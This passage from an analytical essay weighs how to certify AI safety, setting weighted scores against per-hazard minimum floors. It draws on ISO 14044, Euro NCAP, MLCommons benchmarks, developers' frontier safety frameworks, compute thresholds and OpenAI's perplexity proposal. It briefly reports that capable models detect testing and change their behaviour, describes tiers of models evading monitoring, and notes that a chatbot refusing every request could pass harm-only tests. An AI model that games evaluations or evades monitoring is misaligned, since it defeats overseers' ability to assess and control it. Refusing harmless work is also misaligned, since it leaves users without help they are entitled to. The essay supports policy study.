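where *n* is the normalised score on each of the *k* criteria, *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In life-cycle assessment, analysts normalise an impact by dividing it by a reference value, such as the impact of an average person over some period.

The comparison of cups might look like this, using invented figures for 1,000 drinks and reference values of 20 kilograms of greenhouse gases and 200 litres of water. Lower scores are better.

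| | Paper cups | Ceramic mug |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20 kg | 10 kg |
| Water | 100 litres | 250 litres |
| Normalised greenhouse gases | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Normalised water | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Score with weights of 0.7 for climate and 0.3 for water | 0.85 | 0.725 |

With equal weights, the paper cups win. The mug wins if climate has a weight above 0.6. It also wins with equal weights if the analyst chooses 400 litres as the reference value for water, which lowers the scores to 0.625 for the paper cups and 0.5625 for the mug. The reference values can matter as much as the weights, but readers looking for bias may check only the weights.

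A certifier can get weights from a panel of experts, a survey of the public or policy targets, for instance by giving more weight to impacts where a country is furthest from its target. Experts tend to disagree, and survey respondents may give most weight to whatever is in the news. Policy targets have some democratic authority, but few laws set numerical targets for how an AI system behaves. ISO's 2022 specification on weighting explains how to develop weights but recommends no particular method, because every method rests on value choices.

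Some AI researchers have avoided choosing weights. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose grading companies' safety policies from A to F on seven criteria, such as credibility and external scrutiny. They list the lack of weights as a limitation, since the criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

### Why ISO bars weighted scores from public comparisons

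Under ISO 14044, a company may use weighted scores internally, but not in a study meant to support a public claim that its product is as good as or better than a competitor's. The maker of the paper cups could use such a score to choose between two designs. To advertise that its cups are better than the mug, it would have to compare the cups and the mug impact by impact.

The standard describes weighting as "not scientifically based" and notes that people with different preferences can reach different results from the same data. *Weighting*, by the consultancy PRé Sustainability, gives the more practical reason that consumers will not know the implications of a single weighted score. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the rule in its BEES software for life-cycle results, which tells users to select "No Weighting" if they plan to make an environmental claim.

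The EU nevertheless uses weights in its Product Environmental Footprint, the European Commission's method for life-cycle assessment. The method combines 16 kinds of impact into a single score, with climate change counting for about 21%. The Commission's researchers drew on surveys of the public and experts to set the weights, then adjusted them for the reliability of the data on each impact. ISO standards are voluntary, so the Commission was free to depart from them. It also has a better claim than a company promoting its own cups to make value choices for the public. An AI certifier would need a similar claim, which would be harder for a private certifier to establish.

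Where ISO 14044 allows weighting, it calls for analysts to publish the unweighted results alongside the score. An AI certifier could easily do the same, so that a buyer who cares mainly about privacy could look up the privacy result.

Two other passages in ISO 14044 make life-cycle assessment harder to use as a model for AI safety. The standard is not intended for certification, and its impact results "do not predict" safety margins or risks. Life-cycle assessment adds up the damage a product is expected to do in normal use, but it doesn't estimate the chance of a rare disaster, which is a large part of what people fear from advanced AI.

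### Two proposals for a LEED for AI

*SECure* (2020), a paper from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was an early proposal for a "LEEDesque certificate" covering an AI system's environmental and social impacts, so that consumers could match purchases to their values. Under the proposal, developers would also use smaller, more efficient models, spread the computing over idle capacity on people's devices and give users more control over their data. These aims are closer to LEED's than to preventing dangerous behaviour.

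Papakonstantinou and colleagues made a broader proposal for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026. They argue that a minimum standard tends to become a ceiling, because a company that has met it gets no commercial reward for doing more. They favor LEED's approach because a building can earn one of four grades without a perfect result on any criterion. In their AI equivalent, a system that does very well on safety and transparency but has no long-term evidence yet would receive an entry-level certificate and a clear account of what it still lacked.

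Companies could qualify for the lowest tier largely with evidence that responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. For the higher tiers, they would have to show that the system benefits people, for example by improving access to a service. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten instruments and rated none of them "strong" for real-world impact. They take the idea of graded evidence partly from medicine, which ranks expert opinion below observational studies and puts randomised trials near the top.

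The proposal includes no data on whether AI companies stop at the minimum, though the refrigerators that manufacturers designed to just meet the Energy Star limit give it some support. Tiers only partly solve the problem, because each tier has its own threshold, and LEED scores cluster at the cut-offs. Partial credit could also favour the wrong systems. The entry-level certificate goes to systems without long-term evidence, which is the evidence that would reveal slow harms such as people becoming dependent on a chatbot.

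Rewarding benefits in a simple weighted sum could also let them offset serious risks. For example, a medical chatbot that helps thousands of patients could score well even if it occasionally gives one of them dangerous advice. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would limit this by setting a minimum standard on risk that systems must meet to qualify for any tier. They propose design requirements rather than a scoring system, so the weights and the level of that minimum still have to be decided.

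They also accept that buyers may not care enough about a certificate to change what they buy. They propose building it into decisions that buyers and investors already make, through procurement rules, insurance prices and checks by investors.

### The life cycle of an AI system

An AI system's life cycle starts with data and ends when the developer withdraws the system.

| Stage | What an assessor could examine | What a test of the finished model misses |
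|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the data came from and whose personal details they contain | Whether the developer had permission to use them |
| Training | Training methods and the security of the model's files | Whether someone could have stolen or altered the model |
| Testing | Which tests the developer ran and what it did about the results | Failures that the developer found and kept quiet about |
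| Deployment | The tools, instructions and safeguards around the model | Faults that appear only in a particular product |
| Monitoring | Incident records and how quickly the developer fixes faults | Everything that happens after the test |
| Retirement | Deletion of data and help for users who depend on the system | Whether copies remain in use without support |

A test of the finished model covers the results of training fairly well, insofar as they show up in the model's answers, but it reveals little about the other stages. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that the most capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can adjust their behaviour, so evidence from actual use becomes more important. Aviation collects such evidence through mandatory incident reporting, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

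Life-cycle assessment can add up a product's carbon emissions across stages because a kilogram of carbon dioxide from a factory warms the climate as much as a kilogram from a power station. The same method does not work for AI safety, because careful data collection does not undo the harm if a developer ignores reports that its chatbot encourages suicide. AI certification can still borrow the practice of looking at every stage.

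Much of the evidence on those stages also consists of company records, which are harder to check than a refrigerator's electricity use.

### A multi-criteria rating already in use

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, already rates AI companies on many criteria. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which means how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

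The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0). Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

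| Company | Overall | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

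The index covers things that no test of a model could show. Reviewers found, for example, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, and Alibaba has the better grade for governance, so a little more weight on that domain could reverse their order. Meta finished well ahead of both despite a worse grade for current harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring how products behave. Even equal weights for the domains are a value choice, since they make the four indicators of existential safety together count as much as the ten for information sharing.

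The choice of indicators can be just as contentious. One of the ten indicators on information sharing records whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could build very safe products and still oppose that call.

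Only four of the 37 indicators consist of results from standard safety tests of models. For much of the rest, reviewers rely on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A low grade may therefore mean that a company is careless or merely secretive. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs, so a buyer choosing between two Anthropic models couldn't use the index to tell which is safer.

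### What practitioners made of a combined AI label

Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of them in technical jobs, for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) to find out whether people can use a combined label for AI. The study used labels modelled on the EU energy label. Each showed a model's energy use, speed, accuracy and robustness (measured as accuracy on corrupted images), along with a letter grade that combined all four.

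The interviewees compared the labels of two models that recognise objects in pictures. MobileNetV3Small got an A and EfficientNetB4 a C. The model with the A was less robust and was right only 63% of the time, against 81% for the other. It got the better grade because it was faster and used about a third as much energy. That might suit someone sorting holiday photos on a phone, but the grade could badly mislead someone choosing a model to recognise road signs.

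Interviewees liked the labels' simplicity. They made more than 50 remarks about how the labels could help with decisions, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. But they also made 20 remarks expressing confusion about the combined score, including how much each measure counted towards it. One person took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely makes things up. Non-experts found the labels too technical, while experts wanted more detail.

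Seeing energy use on a label also led interviewees to pay more attention to it than they had when talking generally about what they needed from AI. A certifier that leaves a hazard off its label may therefore lead buyers to think less about that hazard.

These findings come from a small group of volunteers, five of whom were former colleagues of the researchers. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the labels. None of the four measures was about harmful behaviour, and choosing a model at work is different from deciding whether a chatbot is safe for a child.

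Several interviewees liked being able to adjust the weights themselves. One engineer said they would find out what the boss wanted, set the weights to match and print the resulting label. Adjustable weights could help a company choose a model for its own use, as Fischer and colleagues suggest, but if developers could set the weights for a public certificate, each would pick the ones that gave its own product an A. A certifier could instead fix the weights for the official grade and publish the separate scores, so that buyers could recalculate the total with their own weights. It could also follow ISO 14044's advice to try several sets of weights, and report whether the grade changes.

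## The case for a minimum on every serious hazard

Trying several sets of weights may show that the ranking of two products depends on the weights. In this invented example, testers scored two AI systems from 0 to 100 on three criteria, with higher scores meaning greater safety.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to weapons misuse | 20 | 60 |
| Privacy | 95 | 60 |
| Transparency | 95 | 60 |
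| Total with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 65 | 60 |
| Total with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| Result with a floor of 50 on each criterion | Fail | Pass |

System A ranks higher whenever weapons misuse has a weight below about 0.47. But someone planning an attack would choose A, and its good privacy score would not help the victims. If certification requires a minimum score of 50 on each criterion, A fails under any weights.

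Giving weapons misuse a very high weight can have the same effect as setting a minimum score for it, but it also lets systems pass with zero on other criteria. Suppose the pass mark is 60. To fail every system that scores below 50 on weapons misuse, including one with perfect scores on everything else, the certifier needs a weight of at least 0.8. A system that scores 75 on weapons misuse then passes even if it scores zero on privacy and transparency, because 0.8 × 75 = 60.

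### The floor rule

If *s* is a system's score on a criterion and *m* is the minimum for that criterion, a system assessed on *k* criteria passes only if

s₁ ≥ m₁, s₂ ≥ m₂, … and sₖ ≥ mₖ

Under a weighted rule, only the total has to reach a threshold, and the weights determine how much a gain on one hazard offsets a loss on another. If weapons misuse has a weight of 0.4 and privacy 0.3, a developer can make up for each point lost on weapons misuse with 1.33 points on privacy. Under the floor rule, no privacy score can make up for a shortfall on weapons misuse.

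The minimums can differ, so a certifier could require 80 on weapons misuse and 40 on transparency. Choosing them is still a value judgement, but it may be an easier one to agree on. Two people who would never agree on how much privacy to give up for a given reduction in weapons risk might both think a score of 20 is too low.

The floor rule alone gives a system that scores 50 on everything the same certificate as one that scores 95. To reward better systems as well, a scheme can add grades above the floors, as LEED partly does with its prerequisites.

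### Stars that depend on the worst score

Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, sets minimum scores for every star rating. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car gets a score out of 100 in each of four stages: safe driving (such as monitoring whether the driver is paying attention), crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Once the scheme is fully phased in, a five-star car needs at least 80 in every stage. Four stars require 70 in every stage, three require 60, two require 50 and one requires 40. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle".

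Suppose a car scores 95 for safe driving, 95 for crash avoidance, 66 for crash protection and 90 for post-crash safety in Euro NCAP's tests. Weighted at 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, these scores average 80, but Euro NCAP uses the weights only to rank the best cars of the year. The 66 for crash protection would normally limit the car to three stars. However, among the first three stages, a car can use up to five surplus points from one stage to fill a gap in the next. Four points from crash avoidance raise crash protection to 70, which is enough for four stars. A car with 64 for crash protection would still get three stars, because five extra points would raise its score only to 69.

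Euro NCAP allows this mainly to make the ratings more stable, since otherwise a single point can cost a car a star. It also argues that technologies in neighbouring stages partly address the same crashes. For example, good brakes can prevent an impact that a strong frame would have made survivable. An AI certifier could likewise let one safeguard compensate for another only where both reduce the same harm. A filter that blocks dangerous answers and a monitoring team that bans dangerous users both reduce weapons misuse, so strength in one could make up for some weakness in the other, but neither protects privacy, so neither should make up for a poor privacy score.

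A minimum score for each stage does not stop good results from offsetting bad ones within that stage, because each stage score is a sum of test results. A car could do well enough in side impacts to offset a dangerous result for the driver's chest in a frontal one. Euro NCAP therefore adds "backstops", which limit a car to at most four stars, whatever its points, if any listed body region is rated red, the worst colour. An AI scheme with a single minimum for "weapons" would have the same problem if a good result on chemical weapons could offset a bad one on biological weapons.

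The EU Ecolabel, whose flower logo has no grades, also relies on minimums. A product must meet every mandatory criterion for its product group, so a detergent that exceeds the limit on toxic substances cannot make up for it with recyclable packaging. For some services, including hotels, applicants must meet all the mandatory criteria and also earn enough points from optional ones, which gives them some of the flexibility of LEED.

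### Two ways to grade a chatbot

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers that builds standard tests, has tried both approaches. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial version that tested 13 openly available models with 43,090 prompts covering seven hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. An automated judge decided which responses were unsafe. Each model received one of five grades, from low to high risk, on each hazard, and its overall grade was the worst of the seven. Vidgen and colleagues chose this rule "to minimize the risk that we overstate the safety" of a system.

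Five of the 13 models were high risk overall, four moderate and four moderate-low. Only three were high risk on every hazard, so the other two were graded high risk because of particular weaknesses that an average might have hidden. These results only demonstrate the method, since the researchers kept the models anonymous and warned against using the trial version to judge real systems.

The best grade required no more than 0.1% unsafe responses, and the other grades depended on a comparison with a reference model. That model gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the prompts on weapons of mass destruction and 3% of those on sex-related crimes. The second-best grade required at most half the reference rate, which is 0.15% for weapons and 1.5% for sex-related crimes. A stricter limit for weapons seems right, but nobody had decided that it should be ten times as strict, and the difference resulted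 only from how the reference model happened to perform.

AILuminate, the current version, covers 12 hazards and grades systems from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system gets a grade for each hazard and an overall grade based on the percentage of its responses that violate the standard. The official test has 12,000 private prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, the overall percentage is an equally weighted average of the hazard percentages, so a low violation rate on one hazard can offset a high rate on another.

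Suppose the reference system gives 10 violating responses on each hazard, 120 in all, and a chatbot gives 50 on weapons and none on anything else. The chatbot's total is less than half the reference system's, so MLCommons grades it Very Good overall. On weapons, it has five times as many violations as the reference system, so its grade there is Poor. Under the 2024 rule, that would have made its overall grade Poor too.

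MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard alongside the overall grade, so a careful buyer could find a Poor on one hazard even when the overall grade is higher. Fewer buyers may check in future, because MLCommons (2026) plans a "risk label" that condenses the results for decision-makers and non-specialists. A simple fix would be to cap the overall grade, as Euro NCAP does. For instance, a system with a Poor on a serious hazard could get no higher than Fair overall.

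### Separate thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Leading AI developers already treat the most severe hazards separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies with published safety frameworks. In these, developers name in advance the capabilities that would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

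OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU rules. The framework covers four hazards: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It addresses severe harms, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets separate capability tiers for three of the hazards.

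| | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Little more help than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Help with known methods of attack | Reliable on complex tasks but below expert level; deceptive only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| Tier 2 | Enables people with basic training to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables small groups to attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks | About as capable as an expert on long tasks; reliably evades many kinds of monitoring |
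| Tier 3 | Enables experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or makes a biological threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Better than top experts at most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that give indirect evidence of whether the model has reached a tier. A low score on some of these tests can help rule a tier out, but OpenAI does not treat a high score as proof that the model has reached it. The company also considers evidence from outside experts and red-teaming, then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because the company could not show otherwise.

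OpenAI then assesses the "residual" risk that remains after safeguards. If this risk is unacceptable for any hazard, the company does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards. The minimum therefore applies to the model and its safeguards together, so a highly capable model can pass. A certifier that copied only the tiers would penalise capability, including the ability to find security flaws so that someone can repair them.

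One hazard is enough to trigger this process. OpenAI announced under its separate Preparedness Framework that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at the lower "High" level. A reassuring result on biology would not have changed OpenAI's conclusion about cyber capabilities.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the listed capability levels. If the model reaches one, Google must judge its safeguards adequate for that hazard before releasing it to the public. But when Google assesses the risk of misuse, it also considers what other public models can do. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a competitor already offers a similar one with few safeguards. A certifier should not adopt this rule, even though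 the reasoning may hold for any single release. Each developer could point to the others, and the minimum would fall to the level of the least careful developer.

These frameworks show that developers can set a separate threshold for each hazard without adding the results together. They are weaker evidence that such thresholds work as minimums, because each company writes and can revise its own framework, and judges its own models. Neither the OpenAI nor the Google framework defines "acceptable" levels of residual risk as numbers that an outside assessor could check.

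### What ten floors do to a safe system

Every added test is another chance to fail a safe system by mistake. Suppose a certifier requires a system to pass tests for ten hazards, and each test wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 60% of safe systems pass all ten (0.95¹⁰), and the certifier rejects the other 40%. In a weighted score, by contrast, random errors on different tests partly cancel out.

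The figure is lower if mistaken failures tend to fall on the same systems, as might happen when one automated judge marks all ten tests. Such judges can make many mistakes. Vidgen and colleagues had people check 660 responses that an automated judge had flagged as unsafe, and the judge was wrong about 302 of them.

To reject only 5% of safe systems overall, the certifier must cut the share of safe systems that each test rejects to about 0.5%. Making the tests easier to pass would let more unsafe systems through, so the tests need to be longer. The chatbot in the earlier calculation, which gave harmful answers at half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, had a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 prompts without a harmful answer. Its chance of passing ten such tests, one for each hazard, is about 1 in 3 million. With about 51,000 prompts per hazard and up to 39 harmful answers allowed on each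 test, it would pass all ten about 95% of the time. A chatbot at or above the limit on any hazard would still have at most a 5% chance of passing. But someone would have to grade half a million answers, and longer tests may not be feasible for hazards that need human experts in a laboratory.

Allowing one retest on each failed hazard is cheaper. If the two attempts are independent, the share of safe systems rejected falls from 40% to about 2.5%. However, a system that had a 5% chance of wrongly passing the test on its worst hazard now has almost a 10% chance.

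The certifier can also set fewer floors. With three instead of ten, and the original 5% error rate on each, it would wrongly reject about 14% of safe systems. This is a good reason to set floors only for serious hazards and grade everything else.

### Useful systems that would fail

Floors can also exclude useful systems even when applied correctly. A model that helps virologists study how a disease spreads has to answer questions that a public chatbot should refuse, so it might fail a floor on biological weapons. A weighted rating could count the model's usefulness in its favour, but to certify it under the floor rule, the certifier would need a separate certificate for systems that only approved laboratories can use.

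Conversely, a system could meet every minimum by being useless. A chatbot that refused every request would pass any test that counts only harmful answers, and the 2024 MLCommons benchmark did not check whether models refused harmless requests. Energy Star avoids a similar problem by requiring certified products to have the features buyers want. Euro NCAP checks for such problems in road tests and may withhold a star rating if false alarms or aggressive steering corrections make a car's safety features unacceptable to drivers. An AI certifier could also set a minimum share of harmless requests that a system must answer properly.

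### Who decides which hazards count

OpenAI and Google disagree about how to handle manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. Google defines a critical capability level for it. OpenAI lists it as a hazard in the governance framework but has not worked out any tiers, because it thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in an earlier update, leaving it to other policies. In the same update, it put several other risks, including nuclear and radiological ones, in a "research" group for risks that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

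OpenAI may be right about monitoring, but its choice illustrates a general danger. Hazards with good tests are the easiest to set minimums for, and these are not necessarily the worst hazards. Vidgen and colleagues identified 13 kinds of hazard and had tests for seven. If a certificate sets minimums for only those seven, a system can perform terribly on the other six and still pass.

A long list of minimums can give lesser hazards the same power to fail a system as grave ones. In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) propose minimum requirements under six principles, which they deliberately avoid ranking: fairness, privacy, safety and robustness, sustainability, transparency, and truthfulness. If a certifier required systems to meet the minimum for all six, a system that used too much electricity would fail, as would one that helped people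 make poison. Similarly, a shortfall in post-crash safety lowers a car's Euro NCAP star rating as much as the same shortfall in crash protection, although the two have weights of 10% and 50% in the annual ranking.

A certifier could sensibly set a minimum wherever good results elsewhere could never justify the harm. Few people would accept an AI system that helps make biological weapons because its documentation is clearer, but many might accept one that uses somewhat more electricity because it is more accurate. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion are one attempt to set minimums by severity. They would leave out a chatbot that encouraged individual users to kill themselves in separate incidents, which a certifier of consumer products could hardly ignore.

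### Does one minimum fit every user?

In *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, Nicholas Judd and Sean McGregor of the Digital Safety Research Institute doubt that one label can describe a general-purpose system. The same answer can be safe for one user and harmful to another. Their example is diet advice, which is much more dangerous for someone with an eating disorder than for most people. Judd and McGregor also cite research in which expert raters often disagreed about whether a chatbot conversation was safe. They warn that a single seal could encourage blind trust.

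Minimums are seriously difficult to apply when the same answer can harm some people and not others, because a certifier has to count answers as harmful or harmless before it can compare a system with any minimum. If it counts ordinary diet tips as harmful, it will fail systems that are fine for most people, but otherwise its certificate will mislead the people at greatest risk.

Judd and McGregor propose labels that vary with the user's circumstances and draw on separate measurements of specific hazards in specific uses. To assess a tool that screens job applicants, for example, they compare the scores it gives to identical CVs with names associated with different ethnic groups. They plan experiments on whether the labels help people reach accurate conclusions, but their paper describes work in progress and offers no evidence yet that people understand personalised labels better than a seal.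 Adapting a label to someone with an eating disorder would also require information about the disorder, which many people would rather not disclose.

Certifiers can answer much of the objection by limiting a certificate to a stated use. MLCommons says AILuminate covers English text conversations between a general-purpose chatbot and a malicious or vulnerable user who has at most moderate knowledge of how to get around safeguards. It does not cover long conversations. MLCommons also plans to adapt its tests to particular industries, regions and languages. Corrêa and Mönig likewise think minimum requirements should depend on the application, the level of risk and the people affected.

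If a product is certified for a stated use, the certifier can choose minimum standards to fit it. A recruitment tool needs a minimum standard on unequal treatment of applicants. A homework helper for teenagers needs a strict one on self-harm, and diet advice should count as risky there because some users will have eating disorders. The standard on help with weapons of mass destruction could stay the same across uses, since such help is dangerous in almost any public product.

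The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build into their own products. Its developer cannot foresee every use, and a company might advertise the model's certificate for a product that the certifier never tested. MLCommons' rules partly address this by requiring a developer that adds new instructions to a tested system to present the result as untested. If the company that makes the homework helper turned it into a companion for lonely teenagers, the company would have to apply for a new certificate, even if the underlying model had not changed.

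## Can one measured property stand in for safety?

A refrigerator's yearly electricity use captures most of what an energy label is meant to convey. Multiplying it by the price of electricity gives the running cost, and multiplying it by the local power supply's emissions per unit of electricity gives most of the pollution. No known measure captures AI safety as well. A homework helper that almost never gives a harmful answer in a test may still leak pupils' data or tell a persistent user how to make a weapon.

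A single measure could still be useful without being that good. How good it has to be depends on what happens at the threshold.

### Certificates and triggers

Applicants want to earn a certificate, but developers would rather stay under a trigger. A trigger is a value at which a developer has to stop or take on duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Suppose a regulator has a general problem-solving exam for AI models. If a score of 140 earned a certificate of reliability, some developers would game the exam to reach it. If the same score triggered an expensive safety review, developers would prefer to score just below it. They might leave out training that helps with the exam, or test the model under conditions in which it does badly. A regulator therefore needs a measure that is hard to inflate if a high score earns a certificate, and one that is hard to understate if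 a high score triggers a review.

Mistakes also have different consequences for certificates and triggers. A certificate given to an unsafe chatbot misleads everyone who relies on it, while a trigger that flags a harmless model only makes its developer do some unnecessary testing. A regulator can therefore accept a rougher measure for a trigger, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model. A model below the trigger receives no certificate, although its developer may be tempted to advertise it as low-risk.

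### Counting operations

Most legal thresholds for AI are based on how much computing went into training a model. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

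Developers can estimate the figure before they start. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the European threshold, and using 17 trillion tokens would exceed it slightly.

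In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using training compute, the computing power used to train a model, mainly because it correlates with capability and risk, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. They recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a way to decide which safeguards a model needs.

The AI Act roughly follows that advice by supplementing its single-measure threshold with a judgement based on several criteria. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, reach among businesses,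 and the number of registered users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but it gives no weights for the criteria.

The EU needs that second route because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training computing needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ operations, developers could match its capability with about 2.8 × 10²³, which is far below the threshold.

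The laws in California and New York use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer, in many cases far fewer, and that these included models at the frontier of capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the disclosures, adds that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. Anthropic was describing its own models, but the disclosure supports stricter rules for Anthropic, so there is less reason than usual to suspect it is self-serving.

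Two models trained with the same total number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. The AI Act's count includes later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, but operations in those stages may add much more capability than the same number would in the first, most expensive stage. A count of training operations also excludes the computing that a reasoning model uses when it answers.

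### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The developer then improves the base model with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and a scoring system rewards its successes.

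To find the pretraining loss, testers give the base model text that it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the testers note the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next. Over *n* tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The logarithms add up to about −3.0, so the loss is 0.75 and the perplexity is 2.1. On average, the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Either figure determines the other, so people in the debate use the two terms almost interchangeably.

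The figure depends heavily on the text used to test the model. OpenAI used its own internal source code, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Code is more predictable than most prose, so the same model would usually have a higher loss on a novel.

The loss also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. If another company split the same passage into six tokens and its model gave the whole passage the same probability, the loss would be 3.0 / 6 = 0.5 instead of 0.75, although the model predicted the passage no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The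 companies would still have to test on the same text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could arrange fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would move to the next limit. Perplexity would therefore help determine when developers stop, but high perplexity would not earn them a certificate.

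The case for perplexity is partly practical. Ordinary benchmarks can no longer distinguish good models once they all score near 100%, while perplexity can keep falling. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the step that may make a model dangerous to use.

Pachocki also argues, more ambitiously, that loss can give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't claim to know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November.

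This argument supports extra caution as loss falls, but it doesn't show where to put the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also noticed the link between 0.76 and new mathematics afterwards, in one company's series of models.

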